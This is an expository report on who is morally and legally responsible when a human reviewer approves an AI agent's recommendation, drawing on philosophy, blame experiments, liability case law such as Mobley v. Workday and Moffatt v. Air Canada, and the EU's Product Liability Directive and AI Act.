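### Knowledge and control in five minutes

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies the two usual conditions for moral responsibility to people who oversee AI systems. The person must have caused or contributed to the outcome, and must have understood the situation well enough to see what was going wrong and how to prevent it. An approval seems to meet the first condition, since the price would not have changed without it. The second condition is harder to meet for a reviewer who has only five minutes and the agent's own summary.

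At the garden-chair retailer, whether the reviewer is to blame depends on what was wrong with the recommendation. A reviewer who approves the 90% price cut on the coffee machine with both prices on the screen had everything needed to stop it. If a proposal ignores the hotel's reservation of 50 chairs, not knowing about the reservation is a poor excuse for approving it, because a quick look at the warehouse record would have shown it.

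Lack of time is a better excuse when the agent has overestimated how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The reviewer might have to repeat the whole analysis to discover this, and they have time to do that for only about 15 of their 300 proposals a week.

Control can also exist only on paper, for example if the process owner routinely reverses rejections or penalises reviewers who miss a daily target.

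People can also be to blame for their earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a reviewer who rushes through 60 proposals in an hour to leave early can't use having only a minute for each as an excuse. If the process owner set that pace, most of the blame is theirs.

### Could nobody be to blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. With an ordinary product, the user knows from the instructions what to expect and so has control over it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. But a learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building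 and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's operator did not choose it. Nobody had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea for his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. Businesses that use an approval queue are trying this remedy. It is practical only because the reviewer spends five minutes on a proposal instead of two hours, so the responsibility gap can return for any fault that a five-minute check would not reveal.

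Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. One argument is that unpredictability does not excuse someone who knowingly relied on something unpredictable. A manager who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, and a process owner who knows that 4% of proposals are faulty has accepted that some will get through. Another is that a machine acts only on the authority of the person who uses it to pursue their goals, and that this person takes on the responsibility before it starts.

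*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, calling it "autonomous" hides the decisions of the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. But Medsker and Virmani still see a serious problem, because no single person controls every step, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing laws and norms do not fit the ways such systems fail. An approval queue solves the problem of speed but adds another person to the chain. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "responsibility abundance" from Kiener (2025) for cases with too many candidates for responsibility. For a faulty price cut, the candidates include the provider's engineers, the process owner, the reviewer and whoever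 decided that two reviewers were enough.

The replies to Matthias make a stronger case that someone is accountable than that someone is to blame. The retailer's process owner chose to use the agent and has to justify that choice, but may be able to, since the agent's price cuts earn money overall even without review. If the process owner tested the agent and staffed the queue sensibly, a 5,000-euro loss from an error that nobody could reasonably have found may be nobody's fault. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes. This arrangement is easier to accept when a chair is badly priced than when a customer is injured.

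### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which one person gets blame that belongs to many. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started it and had kept the reactor running.

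Elish finds a related problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A company could similarly consider its agent to be working correctly whenever a person had the chance to reject the proposal. Every faulty price cut would then count as a reviewer's mistake.

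Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. A retailer should likewise find out what the reviewer's screen showed before it decides who is to blame.

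Her cases show that moral crumple zones occur, but not how often. The operators at Three Mile Island also made mistakes. A reviewer who approves an obviously wrong 90% price cut without reading it deserves some of the blame, even if the process owner is also at fault.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers ask instead whether the people and the software together are under "meaningful human control", a standard they developed for autonomous weapons and have since applied to self-driving cars. It has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

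Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to change its behavior when those reasons change. An image program that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition, even if all its answers so far are right. A pricing agent also fails it if it proposes cuts because reviewers approved similar ones last month, regardless of how much stock there is.

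The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the agent's forecasts are poor for new products, but consider pricing the retailer's responsibility. The reviewer expects to answer for the prices but trusts the forecasts. If nobody else meets both requirements, the system fails the condition even though a person approves every price cut.

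A person does not have to approve each decision either. A process owner who understands the agent's weaknesses, accepts responsibility for its effects and restricts the agent to products it handles well could meet the tracing condition without any reviewers. But the standard is vague about whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Meeting it also does not guarantee good behaviour, because a retailer could fully control an agent and use it to mislead customers.

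### Whom people actually blame

In experiments, people tend to blame a person more for a mistake if that person works with an AI rather than with another person. Nyilasy and colleagues asked 1,801 people in four studies to consider a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The descriptions did not show which member had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher if the other member was an AI than if it was a person. In one study, the averages were 65.6 and 51.4. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the team member. The researchers attribute it to people seeing an AI as less free to choose. The cases were imagined, and the two members shared a task. A reviewer with the final say might be blamed even more.

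Observers hold people slightly more responsible for a decision when the advice they followed came from an AI rather than a human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, with 50 meaning equal shares. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act generously, the adviser's score averaged 37.5 for a human and 35.0 for an AI. But observers did not punish people less for following human advice than for following AI advice.

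Blame also depends on who carries out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which a person and an AI were both involved in a crime. When one told the other to make money, and the other chose to hack banks, participants blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI. An approval step may therefore move blame towards the reviewer, because their click changes the price.

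Several experiments have tested how mock jurors judge a professional who follows or rejects an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected the treatment an AI recommended and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in the United States and Germany. Their 1,202 American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

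| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

A doctor who rejects the standard dose gives the non-standard one, so the fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same treatment. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when they followed the AI's advice and 5.03 when they went against it. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. In both cases, doctors scored 0.42 points higher when they followed the AI's advice. Among 1,358 German laypeople, the differences were smaller, at 0.30 and 0.07, and the 0.07 difference may be due to chance.

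Every doctor in this design had an AI, so it cannot show whether agreeing with an AI protects people or contradicting it harms them. A study of radiologists included a group without one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if there was no AI, 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 65.2%, 63.5% and 78.7% in the same order, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Compared with having no AI, people sided against the radiologist more often when the AI had been right, and only slightly less often, if at all, when it had made the same mistake.

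Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A retailer investigating an approved price cut should therefore know the agent's error rate, so that nobody judges the reviewer on the assumption that the agent is always right.

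Blame also depended on how the professional reached the decision. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who found no brain bleed although the AI had flagged one. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist who had examined the images only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also examined them before the warning.

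All these participants were judging medical professionals and knew that a patient had suffered harm. A manager reviewing a loss of 5,000 euros may judge less severely. The participants' judgments also don't determine what the law requires.

### Defensive approval and defensive rejection

People who expect blame may choose the decision that is easiest to defend. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence consistent with this among Kentucky judges, who decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. The judges could already ask for a computed risk level of low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from people at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

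Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk cases as the comparison group because they received no recommendation. For cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30% to 40%. This estimate allows for the roughly 20% of cases in which judges had not used the risk level before the law required it.

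The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about risk, so Albright suggests that it left them with less to lose from a mistake. If a released person committed a crime, the judge could point to the recommendation. But the data do not show the judges' motives, and some may have deferred to the legislature.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the effect mathematically by treating a mistake as worse for the decision-maker if it also went against the recommendation. A reviewer who cares only about the retailer's losses should reject a cut if the probability that it is faulty is above 7.4%, the break-even point, calculated as 400 ÷ (400 + 5,000).

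Now suppose the reviewer also fears criticism for rejecting a proposal that was sound, and that avoiding this criticism is worth 1,000 euros to them. The threshold rises to

(400 + 1,000) ÷ (400 + 1,000 + 5,000) = 21.9%

This reviewer approves a cut with a 15% chance of being faulty, although such cuts lose the retailer an average of 410 euros. Such defensive approval can happen even if the reviewer reads every proposal carefully.

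Fear of blame for approving faulty cuts has the opposite effect. If avoiding that blame is worth 10,000 euros to the reviewer, and they fear no criticism for rejections, the threshold falls to

400 ÷ (400 + 5,000 + 10,000) = 2.6%

Since 4% of proposals are faulty, a reviewer who cannot tell which ones would then reject every proposal. The retailer would forgo the 110,400 euros a week it could earn with no review.

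Whether reviewers defensively approve or reject recommendations depends partly on which mistakes people can see. Albright notes that when a judge's decision keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have caused trouble if released. Similarly, a company has no record of the profit a rejected price cut would have made, but it can see the loss from a faulty cut that was approved. Blaming reviewers only for visible losses therefore encourages them to reject cuts. Examining a sample of rejected cuts would correct this, but treating every wrong rejection as an offence would encourage defensive approval instead.

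McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software give no recommendation when its confidence is low. The decision-maker then has no recommendation to contradict and can use their own knowledge. This remedy is theoretical, and at the retailer it would suit only the low-confidence cases.

### Does accountability make people check better?

There is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, as Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject, and the evidence is mixed. The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an automated aid that helped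 them identify targets. Students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals responded differently in an earlier study. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Telling reviewers at a company that they are accountable may not make them feel accountable.

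The design of the task may affect how responsible a reviewer feels. Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies, with one, two, four or six possible actions to choose from. People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, while those with two, four or six felt about equally responsible. Participants could also refuse every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone. A reviewer who can choose between two workable prices may therefore feel more responsible than one who can only approve a single price or reject it, if nobody follows up on the rejection. Feeling more responsible did not make people better at the task, as those with one action made the best decisions because the software had removed the wrong actions.

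It probably also matters whether reviewers answer for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). The experiments on automation bias did not compare the two, but outcomes are a poor basis for judging the retailer's reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of the faulty cuts, more than most people managed in the software experiments, still approves six faulty ones a week and would be blamed for each. The results also arrive a month later and depend partly on the weather.

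Under process accountability, the reviewer would have to show that they compared the stock count with the warehouse record and looked into anything unusual. A careful reviewer can do this even when a price cut fails. The mock jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had examined the images twice, which suggests that others would accept such care as a defence. But *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites research in which accountable people sometimes decided worse because they tried to anticipate what someone else wanted. Reviewers who know that an auditor counts opened records may open them all without reading them. Diligence would be harder to fake if reviewers had to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including some that turned out well.

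## Who is liable when an approved recommendation causes harm?

Someone harmed by a business decision can usually claim against the company without working out which employee was to blame. The company may then try to recover the money from its directors, the reviewer or the AI provider. A person's approval of the recommendation seldom changes the outcome of the claim against the company, but it can matter a great deal in the later disputes.

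### The company

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a legal person. An agent cannot own money or appear in court, so nobody can recover anything from it. Courts normally treat its actions as those of the company that used it. If a customer buys a garden chair from a retailer for 48 euros, the contract is with the retailer, whether an employee or an agent chose the price. The retailer may be able to get out of some contracts made by mistake, for example if the buyer must have realised that 50 euros was the wrong price for a 500-euro coffee machine. The same rule would apply if an employee had mistyped the price.

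In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in the Canadian province of British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including its chatbot's answers. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, although another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

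No employee took part in the Air Canada chatbot conversation, so a company whose reviewer approved a decision would find it even harder to deny responsibility for it. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada lost on a negligence claim because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A retailer that could show careful testing and review would have a better defence against such a claim. The same evidence would help less against claims that do not depend on carelessness, including many contract claims.

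A US federal court reasoned similarly about hiring in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating functions such as hiring to a third party. She added that nothing in the federal discrimination laws distinguishes between delegating a task to software and delegating it to a person.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is narrow, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. But if a company's own records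 show that one proposal in 25 is faulty, a court is unlikely to believe that a faulty proposal was unforeseeable.

### Directors and officers

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and decide as a careful person in their position would. Many countries combine this duty with a business judgment rule, under which courts will not hold directors liable just because a decision turned out badly, if they were properly informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the matter. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts intervene only if directors departed drastically from what a careful person would have done. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty.

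Boards do not approve price cuts on garden chairs, but an agent might recommend that a manufacturer close one of its two factories. If the directors agree and the closure proves disastrous, they may say that they relied on expert analysis. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which Uebler (2020) quotes, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on any of these sources:

- the company's records
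- information or reports from its officers, employees or board committees
- advice from any other person, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care

According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, an AI system is not a "person" in this sense, so directors have to rely on the people who use and check it. California's rule also lists the people on whom directors may rely, and an article on JD Supra raises the question of whether an AI's report can qualify at all. A lawyer could argue that an agent's analysis is one of the company's records, but directors would be unwise to depend on that argument. They are safer if the finance director tests the agent's assumptions and presents the analysis as the finance department's own. Simply forwarding the agent's report would add little, because Delaware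 law does not protect "blind reliance" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Section 141(e) mentions only directors, so an officer who acts as process owner cannot count on its protection.

German law sets stricter conditions for relying on legal advice. In its ISION judgment of 20 September 2011, the Federal Court of Justice considered whether management board members could defend an unlawful capital increase by pointing to their lawyers' involvement. The court held that board members must give the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents, that the adviser must be independent and professionally qualified for the question, and that the board members must carefully check whether the advice is plausible.

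An agent does not belong to a profession, so its legal advice would probably fail the ISION test no matter how good it was. But a factory closure is mainly a business question, and the German business judgment rule requires directors to have adequate information, which can include an agent's analysis. The Delaware and German conditions for relying on advice are still a useful guide to how directors should treat that analysis.

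| Condition | Source | What it would mean for the factory closure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful selection | Delaware, for outside advisers | The company has tested the agent on comparable decisions, or has asked a qualified person to check its work |
| Full information | ISION | The agent had the supply contracts, the redundancy costs and the order book, and the proposal lists what was missing |
| Independence | ISION | Nobody told the agent to justify a closure, and its provider does not gain from one |
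| Plausibility check | ISION | The directors compared the main figures with the accounts and asked what would make the other factory the better one to close |

Directors also have to supervise the business. In Delaware, shareholders can bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case, if a board made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or ignored its warnings. One view, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is that directors need not understand how an AI system works internally but must make a good-faith effort to have it tested and supervised. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

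Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that when directors follow an algorithm, courts should defer to them only if the software informs their judgment and does not replace it. Without this limit, the business judgment rule would protect directors who had made no judgment. This is an argument about what the law should be, but it is also a reason for the minutes to record the directors' questions as well as the agent's recommendation.

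### The reviewer

An ordinary employee who approves a bad recommendation is unlikely to face a claim from an outsider. In most legal systems, the employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, and it usually has more money. American discrimination law sometimes exempts employees from personal liability. In *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 decision cited in the *Mobley v. Workday* order, the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under two of the main federal laws against job discrimination. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible.

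The employer may discipline the reviewer or claim compensation from them. German labour courts limit such claims according to how careless the employee was. Employees normally pay nothing for slight negligence, share the loss for ordinary negligence, and may have to pay all of it for gross negligence or deliberate harm. A reviewer who spent five minutes on a price cut and missed an overestimate of demand would probably owe nothing, but one who approved a 90% cut on a coffee machine without looking at the price could owe a substantial amount.

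A reviewer who approves a recommendation they know is unlawful faces a greater risk of liability, because they may have committed a wrong themselves. Some people, such as senior managers of regulated financial firms and professionals who sign their work, also owe duties directly to an authority outside the company.

### What a professional signature adds

The best evidence of what a signature adds comes from court cases against lawyers, many of whom have been punished for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it under Rule 11, a procedural rule. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after they cited at least six non-existent decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, notes that the judge also punished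 them for standing by the invented cases when challenged.

A more recent New York case, *Flycatcher*, had far harsher consequences for both the lawyer and the client. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in the lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, and two later filings also contained false citations. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client, who lost the case without a trial. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The judge held that submitting cases without reading them would have broken Rule 11 even if the lawyer's explanation were true, but did not object to using AI for legal research.

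*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter, which was little more than half over. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

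Most of these decisions did not punish a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it held 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and a payment of more than one dollar in 158. The median payment was 3,000 dollars and the largest was 110,204 dollars. These figures do not show how risky it is for a lawyer to use AI, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed.

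The retailer's reviewers make no comparable promise to a court when they approve a price cut, but many companies also use agents to prepare documents that a lawyer, auditor or engineer has to sign. These professionals may have to answer personally to a court or a professional body, even if their employer pays for the damage. The lawyers' cases suggest that a signer cannot defend an unread document by saying that another AI had checked it. The tool's good reputation is not enough either. In a case that Vaquill AI describes, a lawyer had used a product from an established legal publisher, and a federal appeals court warned that such tools can still make errors.

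### Contracts with the provider

A company that loses money because of a faulty recommendation will first look at its contract with the agent's provider. Business software contracts often cap the provider's liability, exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Suppose the retailer pays 60,000 euros a year for its agent and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If an exchange-rate error in the software produces 200 faulty price cuts that reviewers approve, and the retailer loses a million euros, it can recover at most 60,000 and may recover nothing if the contract excludes lost profits.

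Many legal systems do not enforce such limits in some cases, particularly for deliberate wrongdoing. The limits also do not normally bind outsiders, so an injured customer can claim more than the cap. The retailer may therefore want an indemnity, a promise by the provider to cover certain claims from third parties. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) advises employers that buy hiring software to review indemnities, the provider's promises about bias testing, and their own rights to audit the product. A retailer should also ask for records of which version of the agent produced each proposal, because without them it may be unable to prove that the software was at fault.

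### *Mobley v. Workday*

Outsiders can sometimes sue the provider directly. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

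In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or company, with or without AI. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent. According to the complaint, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, since it recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge noted that without this theory, if a provider secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, neither the provider nor employers who did not know would be liable for intentional discrimination.

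The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

The theory has a weakness. A legal agent normally works under the control of the person it represents, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if employers rarely use it. Employers can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override its recommendations or end the contract. If courts accept this argument, a reviewer's power to override would help make the provider liable as a legal agent. But a reviewer who truly decides each case also supports the provider's claim that it made no decisions.

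Workday makes that claim in a filing of 10 November 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, and Workday has asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. The judge plans a hearing in March on whether the other claims can proceed as a class action, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was the employers' agent. The theory also depends on the wording of American discrimination laws, so it does not make the provider of a pricing agent liable for a bad price.

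### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, will give some injured people a claim that no contract can exclude. It counts software as a product and applies, through the member states' national laws, to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, the court presumes that the product was defective.

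The directive does not cover a company's own business losses. Only human beings can claim as injured persons, and only for the following kinds of damage and the losses that result from them:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes

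A retailer that sells coffee machines for a tenth of their value has lost money, but no individual has suffered any of these kinds of damage. The directive's stated aim is to protect consumers and other individuals, and companies can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. A customer whose only loss was paying too much could not claim under the directive either.

If a defect in the agent and a third party's act or omission, such as a reviewer's mistake, together cause an injury, the provider remains liable to the injured person for the full damage. A company that develops an agent for its own use counts as the agent's manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies an agent it has bought and then puts it into service. For example, adapting a pricing agent to schedule safety inspections of forklift trucks is a substantial modification if the provider had not foreseen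 this use and it creates a new danger.

It is less certain that a bad recommendation makes an agent defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. A provider could therefore argue that its software worked and merely supplied wrong information to a person who was free to reject it. An injured person could reply that the software produced the error and is itself the product. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

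### One faulty approval and four parties

Suppose in 2027 a retailer in the EU has 80 patio heaters in its warehouse. The manufacturer has sent a notice to stop selling them because a valve can leak. The retailer's AI agent, bought that year, misreads this as a notice that the model is being discontinued and proposes selling the heaters at half price. The notice is on the approval screen, but the reviewer reads only the agent's summary and approves the sale. A heater burns a customer, and the retailer spends 30,000 euros on recovering the other 79.

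The customer has a strong claim against the retailer for selling the heater after a safety warning. The agent's misreading is no defence, because the retailer received the notice. The heater's manufacturer is also liable under the Product Liability Directive if the leaking valve caused the burn. Because the retailer is only a distributor, it would be liable under the directive only in limited cases. For example, it would be liable if no responsible business in the EU could be identified and the retailer failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request.

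The directors never saw the proposal, so any claim against them would probably come from the company and concern their supervision of the agent. A single misread notice is weak evidence of poor supervision. The case would be much stronger if they had received two reports of misread safety notices and let the agent continue. How much testing and monitoring of an agent courts will expect from a board is largely unsettled.

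The customer would normally claim against the retailer, but the retailer might discipline the reviewer or try to recover part of its loss from them. The reviewer's position is weaker because the warning was on the screen, although a daily target that left too little time to read it would help their case. Courts have given little guidance on how thoroughly an employee must check an AI agent's work. A reviewer who understood the warning and approved the sale anyway could face a personal claim and possibly criminal charges.

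The customer could claim against the provider that the agent was a defective product, but would have to overcome the argument that the agent had only supplied information. If the claim succeeded, the reviewer's failure to read the notice would not reduce what the provider owed the customer. The retailer cannot use the directive to recover its 30,000 euros and has to rely on its contract. The provider would probably cite the cap, any clause requiring human review, and the approval. The contract and national law would determine whether the approval defeats the retailer's claim or only reduces it.

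## When does the law require a human decision, and what counts as one?

Most business recommendations can legally take effect without a person's approval. The laws on AI and personal data do not stop a retailer's agent from repricing garden chairs, reordering stock or switching to a cheaper packaging supplier. These laws start to matter when a recommendation concerns a particular person and affects something important to them, such as getting or keeping a job, a loan or an insurance policy. Even then, the laws differ on whether somebody has to approve each decision and how much that person must do for the approval to count.

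### Which recommendations the AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These are AI in certain regulated products and a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the list, and the Commission has also published worked examples for employers. Neither is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

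| What the agent recommends | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lower price for a garden chair | No | The use is not on the list |
| Flights and hotels for employees | No | It concerns logistics, and employees can book something else |
| Whether to lend to a company | No | The list covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies |
| Whether to lend to a consumer | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
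| The price of someone's life or health insurance | Yes | The list names both kinds of insurance |
| Which applicants to interview | Yes | It affects who gets hired |
| Who gets the best shifts, based on past performance | Yes | It evaluates workers and affects their pay |
| Which self-employed service provider customers see first | Yes | It affects that person's access to work |

The last row shows that choosing suppliers is not always exempt, since a supplier may be one self-employed person.

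The same agent can be high-risk for one task and not for another. If the garden-chair retailer adapts its pricing agent to rank staff for shifts, the agent becomes high-risk and the retailer may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. Under the draft, an agent marketed for every kind of business task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

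Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks job applicants' backgrounds and gives each a risk score. A person formally reviews the result, but the software is still high-risk because the score heavily influences who advances. A provider can claim an exemption for software that does not profile people if, for example, the software does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The exemption covers software that sorts CVs into a searchable database but not software that ranks candidates. The draft also treats several agents as one system if their combined output influences a decision, so a company cannot avoid the rules by having one agent score the applicants and another write the shortlist.

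### What providers and deployers must do

Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
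- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act may therefore allow recruiters to monitor a hiring agent and intervene instead of approving every rejection.

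Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to pose a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people too.

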